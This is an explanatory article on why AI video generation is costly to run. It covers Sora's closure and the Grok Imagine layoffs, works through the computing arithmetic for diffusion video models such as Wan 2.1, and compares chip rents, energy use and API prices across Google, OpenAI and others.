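# What AI video costs to run, and why OpenAI and SpaceX pulled back while Google and Meta went on

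## What happened to Sora and Grok Imagine?

An AI video generator makes short video clips from a written description, a picture or both. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced in March 2026 that it would close its video generator, Sora. Grok Imagine, which makes both images and video, belongs to SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company. SpaceX acquired it in February 2026 by buying Musk's AI company, xAI. In November, news outlets reported that SpaceX had laid off about 60 people, most of the Grok Imagine team. Google and Meta both released new video models in 2026.

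### The two products

Sora was the name of a series of models, a website, a phone app and a service for software developers. OpenAI previewed the first model in February 2024 and released Sora 2, together with the app, on 30 September 2025. Sora 2 added speech and sound effects that matched the picture. In its launch announcement, *Sora 2 is here* (2025), OpenAI compared the first Sora to GPT-1, its earliest GPT language model, and Sora 2 to GPT-3.5, the model on which ChatGPT first ran. The comparison suggests that OpenAI hoped for a very large audience.

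The Sora app was both a video generator and a social network. Users typed a prompt or supplied a photo with no people in it, then received a 10-second clip to share. They could also verify their own likeness and let friends put them in videos, a feature OpenAI named "cameo". At launch, the app was available only on iPhones and by invitation, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Sora app lets friends swap AI video cameos* (2025).

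Much of this use was free. App users could make about five 10-second clips a day without paying, according to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, an article from the online education company DeepLearning.AI. ChatGPT Plus subscribers, who paid $20 a month, could make a limited number of 15-second clips. ChatGPT Pro subscribers, who paid $200 a month, got a stronger model, Sora 2 Pro, and could make clips of up to 25 seconds at a higher resolution. Most of Sora's revenue came from these subscriptions, but they also covered the rest of ChatGPT, so it is hard to say how much of the subscription revenue was due to Sora.

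The Sora app passed a million downloads about a week and a half after launch, faster than ChatGPT had, and for a time it was the top free app in Apple's App Store. By January, downloads had dropped 45%, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app*, which takes the figure from TechCrunch. Daily users peaked at around a million and soon fell below half that. MacRumors' *OpenAI Discontinuing Sora AI Video App* (2026) attributes part of the decline in interest to OpenAI's own restrictions. After criticism of fake videos of celebrities, living and dead, the company stopped users from depicting celebrities without their express consent.

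Grok Imagine reached users differently, as part of Grok, the chatbot that xAI launched in November 2023 inside X, the social network formerly called Twitter. Imagine makes pictures and video. All Things How described an early version that let users generate or upload an image, then tap to turn it into a six-second clip with sound. Version 1.0 accepted text, images or existing video, and could edit a clip from written instructions, for instance by removing an object or moving the camera. Clips could last up to 10 seconds in the chat interface and 15 seconds through the service for developers.

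X users could make clips for free and post them on X, so xAI did not have to build an audience for video from scratch. Social Media Today, drawing on SpaceX's filings for its share sale, put X at about 550 million monthly users in March 2026 and the Grok chatbot at about 117 million. Neither figure measures how many people made video. Grok also had a more serious scandal over fakes than Sora did. In late 2025, X users exploited it to make sexualised images of real people, including children, without consent. Several countries responded with investigations and bans, according to *xAI’s Cost-Effective Video Generator*, another DeepLearning.AI article.

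Musk founded xAI in 2023, and xAI later bought X, as *xAI Blasts Off* recounts. SpaceX bought xAI on 2 February 2026, as Gerut (2026) reported that day in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion*. SpaceX paid entirely in shares, and Quartz puts xAI's value within the combined company at $250 billion. The AI division is now called SpaceX Super Intelligence, though some news reports still call it xAI.

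### Chronology

- February 2024: OpenAI previews the first Sora model.
- 30 September 2025: OpenAI releases Sora 2 and the Sora app.
- 2 February 2026: SpaceX buys xAI, and Grok Imagine with it.
- 24 March 2026: OpenAI announces that it will close Sora.
- 26 April 2026: OpenAI closes the Sora app and website.
- 24 September 2026: the date OpenAI set for closing Sora to software developers.
- 13 November 2026: news outlets report about 60 layoffs from the Grok Imagine team.
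- During 2026: Google and Meta release new video models.

The closing dates come from OpenAI's help page *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*. The app had been open for just under seven months.

The sources suggest different dates for the layoffs. The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team* placed them within the week before it was published. Kitson (2026), in *Musk turns to selling rivals compute as AI efforts stagnate*, a summary of reporting by The New York Times, mentions the break-up of the team in the same sentence as a tutoring programme that SpaceX ended in September, implying that both happened that month. November is the safer date because The Information reported the layoffs within days.

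OpenAI withdrew Sora altogether, although the researchers behind it went on to work on simulating the physical world for robotics. SpaceX, by contrast, kept Grok Imagine open to users and retained a few people to run it, according to TMTPost's *报道称SpaceX裁撤Grok Imagine视频团队约60名员工，仅留少数人员维持产品*, a Chinese news brief of 13 November.

### Terms for counting computing and its cost

A GPU (graphics processing unit) is a specialised chip that does many simple calculations at the same time. Engineers first designed GPUs for computer graphics, but developers now train and run most AI models on them. Google also uses its own equivalent, the TPU. A GPU-hour is one GPU used for one hour, or ten GPUs used for six minutes. Data centre owners rent out chips by the GPU-hour, which makes it easy to convert an amount of computing into money.

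Training is the computing that produces a model, and a company pays for it once, however many clips people go on to make. Inference is the computing that the finished model uses each time it answers a request. For a video generator, each request means making a clip, so the cost of inference rises with every clip. Closing an app ends the inference cost of serving its users but doesn't recover the money already spent on training. A company that gives up on video altogether also avoids the cost of training the next model.

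An API (application programming interface) lets one company's software send requests to another company's model. The API price is what a developer pays for each request. For video, sellers usually quote it per second or per minute of output. Grok Imagine 1.0, for example, cost developers $4.20 a minute, which is 7 cents a second or 70 cents for a 10-second clip. The price may be far from what the clip cost to make, because a seller may add a wide margin or sell below cost for a while to win customers.

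Opportunity cost is what a resource would have earned in its best alternative use. Suppose a couple rent a small flat they own to a cousin for $500 a month, which covers the bills with a little to spare. Another tenant would pay $1,500. The opportunity cost of the cousin's stay is $1,500 a month, so the couple are $1,000 a month worse off than if they rented to the other tenant, even though their bank balance still rises slightly each month.

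When chips are scarce, SpaceX can't use them to make clips for X users without giving up the rent they could earn. It rents computing capacity to other AI companies, including direct competitors. *Musk Admits SpaceX Is Falling Behind in AI* (Faisal, 2026), citing the New York Times, reports that Anthropic will pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity it ordered is in place in December, and that Google pays roughly $800 million. Musk has pressed his engineers to focus more on revenue per GPU, or income per chip, and less on technical test scores. By that measure, a video tool could cover its electricity costs and still look like a poor use of the hardware.

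### Three grades of evidence

Very little of what follows comes from published accounts, so it matters who is speaking.

Company statements are the most reliable sources for dates, features and prices. These include SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the prospectus for its sale of shares, which deserves somewhat more weight because securities law penalises false statements in it. Company statements are less reliable about motives, since companies choose which reasons to give. When OpenAI closed Sora, its spokesperson Kayla Wood told The Verge that the research team would concentrate on simulation "as we focus and compute demand grows", in a statement reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. "Compute" means computing capacity. Wood gave no figure for how much of it Sora had used.

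Reports based on unnamed sources fill many of the gaps. The Information attributed its account of the Grok Imagine layoffs to "people familiar with the situation". The New York Times relied on three such people for what Musk told his staff about revenue per chip. People inside a company may well know the true figures, but a reader cannot check what they saw or why they chose to talk. The widely repeated figure for Sora's losses, about $1 million a day, is best treated the same way. DeepLearning.AI gives it in an article based largely on Wall Street Journal reporting, and does not trace it to any accounts OpenAI has published.

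Some of these accounts repeat earlier reporting, which can make the evidence look stronger than it is. Kitson and Faisal both retell the same New York Times report. TMTPost's brief also attributes the layoffs to an existing report, so its figure of 60 does not independently confirm The Information's.

Outside analysts can't see the company's accounts, so they estimate its costs from what anyone can observe. The testing firm Artificial Analysis found that Sora 2 Pro took 448 seconds on average to produce a video, against 110 seconds for Grok Imagine 1.0. To convert that time into a cost, an analyst has to guess how many chips were used. If eight GPUs spent the whole 448 seconds on one video, it used almost exactly one GPU-hour. A single GPU would have used an eighth of that, and less still if the request spent part of the time in a queue. Even when the time is measured accurately, the cost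 estimate could easily be off by a factor of eight. To estimate a company's daily spending, an analyst also has to guess how many clips it produces.

### An explanation to be tested

The most obvious explanation for the two retreats is that video took too much computing. DeepLearning.AI's article on Sora concludes that the costs of training and running video models "proved too great to bear". That may be right, but it is a hypothesis. It could mean that clips cost more to make than they brought in, or that the companies could have earned more by using the chips for something else, which might be true even if the video service was profitable.

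OpenAI might have had reason to drop Sora even if computing had been cheap. Sora's audience was shrinking, and by the time OpenAI announced the closure, Sora 2 Pro ranked only 19th among text-to-video models on Artificial Analysis. Cost alone is an even weaker explanation for what happened to Grok Imagine. Version 1.0 entered the same rankings in first place, at about a seventh of Sora 2 Pro's API price, but SpaceX still broke up most of the team.

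Google's and Meta's models also use computing power for every clip, so the expense of video cannot by itself explain why those companies continued while OpenAI and SpaceX pulled back. If expense did drive the pullback, Google and Meta must differ in what they pay for computing, what they earn from video, or what else they could do with the chips.

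## Why does a few seconds of video take so much computing?

Most current video generators make a clip by starting from random noise and cleaning it up in repeated passes. In every pass, the model compares each part of the clip with all the others. A five-second clip can take a hundred passes, which on one well-known open model takes about half an hour on a single high-end GPU.

That model is Wan 2.1, which the Chinese company Alibaba released in 2025. OpenAI and Google haven't published the designs of Sora and Veo, Google's video model, so outsiders can't count the operations those models perform. Alibaba published Wan's code, the finished model and a technical report, *Wan* (2025). The worked example below uses the larger of Wan 2.1's two versions, which has 14 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Commercial models may be larger or smaller and probably run on better-tuned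 software, so Wan is a better guide to how costs grow than to what any particular company pays.

### From a prompt to a clip

Generation begins with a text encoder, a separate network that converts the prompt into numbers the video model can use. Wan's encoder turns every prompt, long or short, into 512 text tokens. This happens once per clip and takes very little computing. Alibaba suggests letting a language model expand short prompts first, because users' prompts are far shorter than the detailed captions Wan was trained on.

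The video model works on compressed video rather than on pixels. A separate network, the autoencoder, is trained to compress video and rebuild it afterwards. An 81-frame clip at 720p (1,280 by 720 pixels) contains about 224 million colour values. Wan's compressed version has about 4.8 million, or 46 times fewer. To make a new clip, the software first fills a grid of this compressed size with random numbers.

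Turning that noise into a clip is the job of a diffusion model. During training, Wan's developers took a real clip in compressed form, x₁, and mixed it with random noise, x₀:

x_t = t·x₁ + (1 − t)·x₀

Here t runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the finished clip). The network learned to predict x₁ − x₀, the direction from the noise to the clip. To generate a clip, the software starts with a grid of pure noise and repeats a denoising step, in which it feeds the current grid into the network and moves the whole grid a little way in the predicted direction.

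One big step would take much less computing, but the result is usually poor. At the start, a huge number of different clips could fit the prompt, so the network predicts roughly their average, which would look like a blur. As shapes emerge, fewer clips remain possible, and the prediction becomes sharper and changes direction. Wan takes about 50 steps. Developers have found ways to use far fewer, at some risk to quality.

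The network that makes these predictions is a transformer, the same kind of network that powers chatbots. It divides the compressed grid into video tokens, blocks that each cover 16 by 16 pixels across four frames. Each of its 40 layers does two main things. It runs every token separately through the layer's parameters, and it performs attention, which compares each token with every other and updates it with information from the relevant ones. Attention helps keep a person's face the same from the beginning of the clip to the end, even if they turn away in between.

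Each step normally requires two passes through the transformer, one with the prompt and one without it. The software then multiplies the difference between the two predictions, by five in Alibaba's example code. This technique, called classifier-free guidance, makes the clip follow the prompt more closely but doubles the computing, so 50 steps require 100 passes.

After the last step, the decoder, which is the second half of the autoencoder, converts the compressed grid back into pixels. In *Video Killed the Energy Budget*, Delavande, Pierrard and Luccioni (2025) measured the smaller Wan model and found that nearly all the work was in the repeated passes through the transformer, with little in the decoder and text encoder.

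Wan 2.1 makes silent clips, but some newer models generate sound along with the picture. *LTX-2* (HaCohen, Brazowski and colleagues, 2026) explains one way to do this. LTX-2, an open model from the software company Lightricks, has a transformer with 14 billion parameters for video and a narrower one with 5 billion for audio. The two remove noise at the same time and exchange information in every layer, which helps lip movements match speech. Sound adds very few tokens. Each covers about a twenty-fifth of a second, so five seconds of sound need only about 125. Guidance may add more computing, because LTX-2's formula needs a third prediction at every step, made without the link between sound and picture, while ordinary guidance needs only two.

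### The arithmetic for one clip

Wan's standard clip has 81 frames, which last five seconds at 16 frames per second. The autoencoder compresses the first frame on its own and the other 80 in groups of four, giving 21 time slices. It also shrinks height and width by a factor of eight, and the transformer groups the result into two-by-two patches. Each patch therefore covers 16 by 16 pixels, so a picture of 720 by 1,280 pixels becomes 45 by 80 patches. Multiplying 21 by 45 by 80 gives 75,600 tokens.

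A simple formula gives the approximate number of operations (single multiplications or additions) in one pass:

operations ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens + 4 × layers × tokens² × width

The first term counts the work done on each token separately, which is one multiplication and one addition per parameter. This overcounts by about 5% of the total here because some parameters process only the prompt. The second term counts the work done in attention. "Width" is how many numbers the model uses to represent each token. For each pair of tokens, a layer compares the two lists of numbers, then uses the result to mix information from one token into the other. Each of these two steps takes one multiplication and one addition per number in the list, which gives the factor of 4. Alibaba's technical report uses the same factor.

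Alibaba's model card, *Wan2.1 FLF2V 14B 720P* (2025), lists 40 layers and a width of 5,120. Layers with the dimensions it gives add up to about 14 billion parameters, which matches the model's name. The first term comes to 2.1 × 10¹⁵ operations and the second to 4.7 × 10¹⁵. One pass takes about 6.8 × 10¹⁵ operations, more than two-thirds of them for attention, and a hundred passes take about 6.8 × 10¹⁷.

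Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre GPU, can in theory perform 989 trillion operations a second at the precision Wan normally uses, but no real program reaches that speed. Delavande and colleagues estimated that Wan reached 45.6% of it, at which rate the clip would take 25 minutes. When they ran the 14-billion-parameter model, it took 1,875 seconds, just over 31 minutes. Novita AI's *Choosing the Right GPU for Your Wan 2.1* reproduces Alibaba's own timing, which was almost the same at 1,838 seconds.

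The 45.6% figure is probably too high, and it accounts for more of the six-minute shortfall than the formula does. Delavande and colleagues derived it from the smaller Wan model, assuming 32 layers and a width of 2,048, but Alibaba's model card gives 30 layers and a width of 1,536. With those dimensions, the model performs fewer operations in the same measured time, so the chip runs at about 31% of its maximum speed. For the larger model, 1,875 seconds implies about 37%. Both fall within the range of 30% to 63% that Delavande and colleagues cite for large transformers on H100s.

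Using more GPUs produces a clip sooner but doesn't reduce the computing it takes. With eight GPUs, Alibaba made the clip in 288 seconds, 6.4 times as fast as with one. The total rose from 0.51 to 0.64 GPU-hours because the GPUs spent some of their time exchanging data.

### Longer clips, sharper pictures and more steps

The figures below apply the same formula to clips more demanding than the standard one, using the 14-billion-parameter model with two passes per step.

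| Clip | Tokens | Operations | Cost relative to the standard clip |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 seconds, 480p | 32,760 | 1.8 × 10¹⁷ | 0.26 |
| 5 seconds, 720p, 25 steps | 75,600 | 3.4 × 10¹⁷ | 0.5 |
| **5 seconds, 720p, 50 steps** | 75,600 | 6.8 × 10¹⁷ | 1 |
| 5 seconds, 720p, 24 frames per second | 111,600 | 1.3 × 10¹⁸ | 2.0 |
| 10 seconds, 720p | 147,600 | 2.2 × 10¹⁸ | 3.2 |
| 5 seconds, 1080p | 171,360 | 2.9 × 10¹⁸ | 4.2 |
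| 5 seconds, 1440p | 302,400 | 8.3 × 10¹⁸ | 12 |

These figures cover only the computing. Alibaba trained Wan on five-second clips at up to 720p, so a ten-second clip might look bad as well as cost more.

Halving the number of steps halves the computing, because every step involves the same work. Delavande and colleagues varied the number of steps from 1 to 200 and found that their predictions were within 2% of the measured times. Doubling a clip's length roughly doubles the number of tokens, which doubles the first term of the formula but quadruples the computing for attention. A ten-second clip therefore takes about 3.2 times as much computing as a five-second one. Making two separate five-second clips would take less, but nothing in the model would ensure that the second continued smoothly from the first.

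Doubling the resolution adds even more computing, because it doubles both height and width. A 1440p clip has four times as many tokens as a 720p clip, so it needs 16 times as much computing for attention and about 12 times as much overall.

Delavande and colleagues describe steeper growth, with the computing required quadrupling whenever length, height or width doubles. That is close to right for the smaller model they tested, in which attention accounts for about 84% of the operations, but too steep for models or clips in which other operations make up a significant share. In the larger Wan model, attention requires more computing than all other operations combined only above about 34,000 tokens, slightly more than a standard 480p clip contains.

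Tests on other models show the same pattern. *INTRA* (2026) timed a later Wan model with 5 billion parameters on Nvidia's older A100 chip. Attention took 12% of each pass at about 5,000 tokens, 44% at 27,000 and 60% at 54,000. As the number of tokens almost doubled from 27,000 to 54,000, attention time rose 3.9 times, very nearly the square of that increase, while the whole pass took about 2.8 times as long. The *HunyuanVideo 1.5 Technical Report* (2025), on an open model from another developer, gives 2.0 seconds per step for a 121-frame clip at 720p and 5.5 seconds for 241 frames, which is 2.7 times as long for twice the length.

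A model's size is therefore a poor guide to how much energy its clips use. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured the energy use of 46 AI models of various kinds on recent Nvidia chips. One video model with 5 billion parameters used more energy per clip than Wan's 14-billion-parameter model, largely because it generated video at a higher resolution.

Developers can also design a model to need fewer tokens. LTX-2 compresses video more heavily than Wan does, and HaCohen and colleagues report that it takes 1.22 seconds per step on an H100, against 22.3 seconds for a later 14-billion-parameter version of Wan. Both models were generating 121 frames at 720p, and LTX-2 was also generating sound. The comparison comes from LTX-2's own developers, but an 18-fold gap is too large to be explained by a favorable choice of test. The half-hour figure for a clip reflects one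 design running on publicly available software, and a company with good engineers could do much better.

### How a text answer compares

A language model that also has 14 billion parameters needs about 2 × 14 billion × 500 operations, or 1.4 × 10¹³, to write a 500-token answer (a little under 400 words). Attention adds very little to that total for such a short text. Wan's standard clip takes about 49,000 times as many operations because it has 151 times as many tokens, the model processes each token 100 times instead of once, and attention multiplies the operations in each pass by about 3.2.

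The ratio depends heavily on which chatbot answer is used for comparison. Many chatbots now write out long chains of reasoning before they reply. In Chung and colleagues' tests, answers to hard problems averaged about 7,000 tokens, compared with about 700 for ordinary conversation. A 7,000-token answer from the same model would lower the ratio to about 3,500, and a larger language model would lower it further.

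Companies pay for chips by the hour, and a chip that is generating text can spend most of its time waiting. So a clip that takes 49,000 times as much computing as the short answer doesn't necessarily cost 49,000 times as much money.

A language model writes one token at a time, because each new token depends on those before it. For every token, the chip must fetch the model's parameters from memory. At two bytes each, 14 billion parameters take up 28 gigabytes. An H100 can read about 3.35 terabytes a second, so fetching them takes about 8 milliseconds, while the arithmetic for one token would take about 0.03 milliseconds at full speed. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of chip designs, describes how the chip uses each fetched parameter only once before moving on, which leaves its arithmetic units idle.

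At that rate, a 500-token answer takes an H100 about 4.2 seconds if the chip is serving only one person. Wan's clip took 1,875 seconds, about 450 times as long. That ratio is less than a hundredth of the ratio between their operation counts.

### Why chats can share a chip

Most chat services process many conversations together in a batch on the same chip. The chip fetches the model's parameters once and uses them to write the next token in every conversation, so adding another conversation costs almost nothing until the chip reaches capacity.

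If 32 people share the chip, each 500-token answer uses about 0.13 seconds of its time, and Wan's clip costs as much as 14,000 answers. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) gives a formula for the batch size at which fetching the parameters and doing the arithmetic take equally long:

best batch size = bytes per parameter × operations per second ÷ (2 × bytes read per second)

For an H100 and two-byte parameters, this comes to about 295 conversations. Adding conversations beyond that makes everyone wait longer without making each answer cheaper.

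Experiments broadly support the formula. *PAPI* (2025) reports tests of a 30-billion-parameter language model on an A100, for which the formula gives a best batch of about 160 tokens. The software checked eight guessed tokens per user at once. Memory speed was the limit with up to 16 users (128 tokens), and arithmetic became the limit for the main part of the model with 32 users (256 tokens). The predicted batch size falls between the two.

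Real services fall short of this ideal, partly because each conversation also needs its own notes on the text so far, called the key-value cache. The chip has to read each user's notes separately, so sharing doesn't reduce that part of the work. Long conversations also fill up the chip's memory. On one of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, Chung and colleagues could fit 512 ordinary conversations with a 32-billion-parameter model, but only 128 when the model was working through hard problems.

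So the busier the text chips are, the less the operation count overstates the gap in cost. The H100 running Wan reached about 37% of its maximum speed. If fetching parameters were the only delay, a text service would need about 110 simultaneous conversations on each chip to match that, and with fewer, the count would overstate the gap. For a very busy service, the overstatement may be small. Chung and colleagues' energy figures imply that a 480p Wan clip used about 3,000 times as much energy as an ordinary answer from the 32-billion-parameter model, while counting operations gives a ratio of about 4,500, assuming they ran Wan with its usual settings.

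Video gains much less from sharing each fetch among users. All 75,600 tokens in Wan's clip go through the parameters together, so a single clip already uses each parameter 75,600 times per fetch. Fetching the parameters takes about 8 milliseconds of a pass that lasts almost 19 seconds. Processing a second user's clip alongside the first would save one 8-millisecond fetch, but the chip would still have to do twice the arithmetic.

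*DDiT* (2025) tested batches of one to eight clips on OpenSora, an open video model unrelated to OpenAI's Sora. At higher resolutions, larger batches hardly changed the number of clips finished per minute, and one request was enough to keep the GPU fully busy. The paper recommends making clips one at a time, since batching mainly makes users wait longer. *TridentServe* (2025) found that batching helped diffusion models only with low-resolution images. In *Argus* (2025), a study of image generators, even a very small model stopped benefiting from larger batches at about four images.

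A chat service with room in its batches can therefore take on another user at almost no extra cost, but a video service whose chips are already busy has to add more chips for each extra clip or make users wait.

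## What does one clip cost to make, and what do buyers pay?

A five-second clip at 720p uses about 6 cents to $1.80 of chip time, depending on the model and how well its software uses the chip. A ten-second clip uses about 24 cents to almost $6. Google charges 70 cents for ten seconds, which is well within that range, so the price alone doesn't show whether Google makes or loses money on a clip.

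### Time and energy on one chip

The best public measurements come from Delavande and colleagues, who ran the larger Wan model and six other open models on a single H100, each at its default settings with 50 prompts. For each prompt, they ran the model twice to warm up the chip, then averaged five more runs. Sensors recorded the energy the GPU and CPU used, and software estimated how much the memory used.

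| Model | Clip | Time on one H100 | Energy |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| AnimateDiff | 1.6 seconds, 512 × 512 | 0.7 s | 0.14 Wh |
| LTX-Video 0.9.7 | 5 seconds, 704 × 512 | 9.7 s | 3.7 Wh |
| CogVideoX-2B | 6 seconds, 720 × 480 | 51 s | 9.7 Wh |
| CogVideoX-5B | 6 seconds, 720 × 480 | 124 s | 25 Wh |
| Mochi 1 | 3 seconds, 848 × 480 | 263 s | 52 Wh |
| Wan 2.1, 1.3 billion parameters | 5 seconds, 1,280 × 720 | 410 s | 90 Wh |
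| Wan 2.1, 14 billion parameters | 5 seconds, 1,280 × 720 | 1,875 s | 415 Wh |

The most demanding model used about 3,000 times as much energy as the least demanding, AnimateDiff, but the clips are hardly comparable. AnimateDiff's clip is tiny and lasts less than two seconds. Delavande and colleagues didn't rate how good any of the clips looked.

The table's energy and time figures for LTX-Video are inconsistent. To use that much energy in 9.7 seconds, the GPU would have had to draw about 1,170 watts, and an H100 is limited to about 700. The software counted memory at a roughly constant 38 watts for the other models. Based on that rate and LTX-Video's memory energy, it would have run for about 18 seconds, which is probably closer to the true time.

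Chung and colleagues measured GPU energy on Nvidia's newer B200 chip and got between 7 and 322 watt-hours per clip. The highest figure was for HunyuanVideo, an open model that made 129 frames at 720p. The larger Wan model used about a quarter as much energy at 480p, or about 80 watt-hours. By the earlier formula for counting operations, a 480p clip needs 0.26 times as many operations as a 720p clip. Multiplying Delavande and colleagues' GPU figure of 360 watt-hours by 0.26 gives 94 watt-hours, which agrees well with the Wan figure given that the two teams used different chips and software.

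Other published figures are much further apart. *Toward Sustainable Generative AI* (2025), a review of the field, gives 3.4 megajoules, or about 940 watt-hours, for a five-second clip from CogVideoX. That is more than 40 times the GPU energy Delavande and colleagues measured for the larger of their two CogVideoX models. Sasha Luccioni worked on both sets of tests, so a dispute over method probably doesn't explain the gap. The tests may have used different versions of the model. Chung and colleagues ran a later version, CogVideoX 1.5, which makes video at 1,360 by 768 pixels, about three times as many pixels per frame as the earlier version.

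All of these models are open, but most buyers use closed ones. *Measured from the feed* (Coignion, Bugeau and colleagues, 2026) tries to extend the open-model results to closed models as part of an estimate of the whole industry's environmental footprint. It starts from Delavande and colleagues' timings of the smaller Wan model, then adjusts them to match an estimate for a commercial service. Jegham, Gamazaychikov and Luccioni produced that estimate in July 2026, when they worked out the likely energy use of several closed models from their probable design and visible settings.

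Coignion and colleagues list 31 watt-hours for an eight-second 720p clip from Google's Veo 3, 40 for Veo 3.1 and 102 for Seedance 1.5, a model from the Chinese company ByteDance. All the figures assume an H100, although Google can run Veo on its own TPUs. An H100 drawing 700 watts would take about 200 seconds to make the Veo 3.1 clip and about 525 to make the Seedance one.

These estimates are less trustworthy than the measurements. The same list puts the larger Wan model at 383 watt-hours for eight seconds at 24 frames per second, or 192 frames. Delavande and colleagues measured 360 watt-hours for only 81 frames, and the formula predicts that the longer clip takes about 4.5 times as much work. The Wan entry probably describes a shorter clip or assumes much faster software. If the Seedance entry also describes a shorter clip, 525 seconds is too low.

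### From chip time to dollars

Electricity is a small part of the cost. An H100 at full load draws about 700 watts. Coignion and colleagues multiply GPU power by about 2.6 to cover the rest of the server, the network and the cooling, which brings the total to about 1.8 kilowatts. At an assumed price of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour (tariffs vary widely), the electricity to run the chip for an hour costs about 18 cents.

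Renting the same chip for an hour cost $2.74 in mid-October 2026, according to an index of actual transactions reported in EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Electricity would account for about 7% of the rent, or 13% if electricity cost twice as much. The rest pays for the chip, the server, the building, the staff and the owner's profit. For the larger Wan model's five-second clip, the rent comes to $1.43, including about 9 cents for electricity.

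Reported rents vary by source and date. EconoTimes also gives a median advertised price of $3.53 an hour for the same week, based on 36 listings. Customers may pay less than advertised prices, especially large buyers who negotiate discounts.

The rent for an H100 also rose 22% in a month, reaching $3.28 an hour on 7 September on Ornn, a platform for trading computing capacity, as 정 (2026) reported in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*. Nvidia launched the H100 in 2022, and chips that old normally get cheaper. 정 attributes the rise to a shortage of newer chips, which sent buyers back to older ones.

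The B200 rented for $6.75 an hour on Ornn at that time. By 28 November its implied rent was $9.52, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), though the two figures may come from different indices.

At September's rents, a clip would have cost about a tenth less on the newer B200 than on an H100, if both chips reached the same fraction of their top speed. The B200 can in theory do 2.27 times as many operations per second, but it cost 2.06 times as much to rent. When Chung and colleagues compared the two chips under the same time limits, the B200 used a median of 4% less energy for video.

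The table below converts chip time to dollars, using $2.74 an hour for the lower figure and $3.53 for the higher one.

| Model at 720p | 5 seconds | 10 seconds |
|---|---:|---:|
| Veo 3.1, estimated as if on an H100 | $0.06–0.08 | $0.24–0.30 |
| Seedance 1.5, estimated | $0.17–0.22 | $0.61–0.79 |
| Wan 2.1, 1.3 billion parameters, public software | $0.31–0.40 | $1.10–1.41 |
| Wan 2.1, 14 billion parameters, public software | $1.43–1.84 | $4.60–5.90 |

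Only the five-second Wan figures are based on measured times. The ten-second ones come from the operations formula. The Veo and Seedance figures are extrapolated from the eight-second estimates, assuming that computing grows with clip length as it does in the smaller Wan model. Wan's clips run at 16 frames per second and the others at 24, so the gap between the open and closed models is wider than the table shows.

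Chips also cost money when nobody is using them. To avoid long queues, a service needs enough chips for its busiest hours, and many sit idle the rest of the time. Coignion and colleagues tracked the public videos posted on Sora and the running total that HeyGen, another video service, displayed on its website. Average output was 62% of the peak at Sora and 46% at HeyGen.

If a company kept enough chips to meet peak demand and used them for nothing else, a demand pattern like Sora's would raise the cost of a ten-second Seedance clip from $0.61–$0.79 to $0.98–$1.27. A pattern like HeyGen's would more than double the cost. A company that can use the idle chips for other work, such as training, avoids much of this expense.

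### What sellers charge

On 5 November 2026, Google released Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, which makes and edits clips of up to 15 seconds. Its announced price is 30% lower than the previous version's (Nangia, 2026, *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*).

Google bills developers by the token. TrustList's *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (2026), which restates Google's price pages, lists 720p video at 5,792 tokens per second and $12 per million tokens, or just under 7 cents a second. The previous version, Omni 1.1 Flash, cost $17.50 per million tokens, or about 10 cents a second, according to eesel AI's *Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash pricing*. Google scheduled requests for the old version to start going to the new one on 3 December, at the new price.

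Veo 3.1 Fast, the quicker version of Google's other video model, also cost 10 cents a second in the summer, according to the training company Build Fast with AI. Grok Imagine's price is for version 1.0. The Sora 2 Pro figure is approximate because it comes from DeepLearning.AI's comparison, in which Grok Imagine cost about a seventh as much.

| Model | Price per second | 10-second clip |
|---|---:|---:|
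| Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, 360p | $0.023 | $0.23 |
| **Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, 720p** | $0.07 | $0.70 |
| Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, 1080p | $0.104 | $1.04 |
| Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, 4K | $0.209 | $2.09 |
| Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash, 720p (replaced) | $0.10 | $1.00 |
| Veo 3.1 Fast, 720p | $0.10 | $1.00 |
| Grok Imagine 1.0 | $0.07 | $0.70 |
| Sora 2 Pro (withdrawn) | about $0.50 | about $5 |

Prices elsewhere vary just as much. Coignion and colleagues cite FairStack, a service that charges between 7 cents and $1.50 for a clip of five to eight seconds and publishes its own costs.

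They use that range to check their estimate for Seedance. At the rents they found, from $2.16 to $7.92 an hour, 525 seconds of chip time costs between 30 cents and $1.20, which falls within FairStack's price range. But the check is weak. FairStack's highest price is about 20 times its lowest, so a badly wrong estimate could also have passed.

Google charges the same per second for an Omni clip of any length, so 15 seconds costs three times as much as five. In the larger Wan model, however, tripling the length multiplies the computing operations by 6.7. Either Omni's design handles long clips more efficiently, or Google earns less per second on them.

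Price also rises slowly with resolution. A 4K clip has nine times as many pixels as a 720p clip but costs three times as much. If the larger Wan model made 4K video directly, it would need nearly 60 times as many operations as it does for 720p. Google instead makes its 4K clips by upsampling, in which software enlarges a smaller video and fills in the missing detail.

### Why the price doesn't reveal the cost

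If Omni needed as much computing as the estimate for Veo 3.1, ten seconds of video would use 24 to 30 cents of chip time at market rents, and a price of 70 cents would leave a comfortable margin. If it needed as much as Seedance 1.5, and its chips sat idle as often as Sora's pattern suggests, the same clip would cost about a dollar or more and Google would lose money on every sale. Google hasn't published enough about Omni for outsiders to tell which case is closer.

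Google may have cut the price because it found a cheaper way to make clips, or it may have accepted a thinner margin to win customers from competitors. It made the cut in an autumn when chip rents were rising. That seems to favor the first explanation, though less strongly because Google owns TPUs and doesn't pay market rent for them. The rent still matters as an opportunity cost if Google could have leased those chips to someone else.

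Users also throw away many of the clips they make. Grok Imagine produced about four variations for each prompt, according to Coignion and colleagues. If a user kept only one, xAI paid for four clips to provide it. Developers who buy clips through an API pay for the discarded ones themselves. An advertising agency that needed four attempts to get a usable ten-second shot from Omni would pay $2.80 for it.

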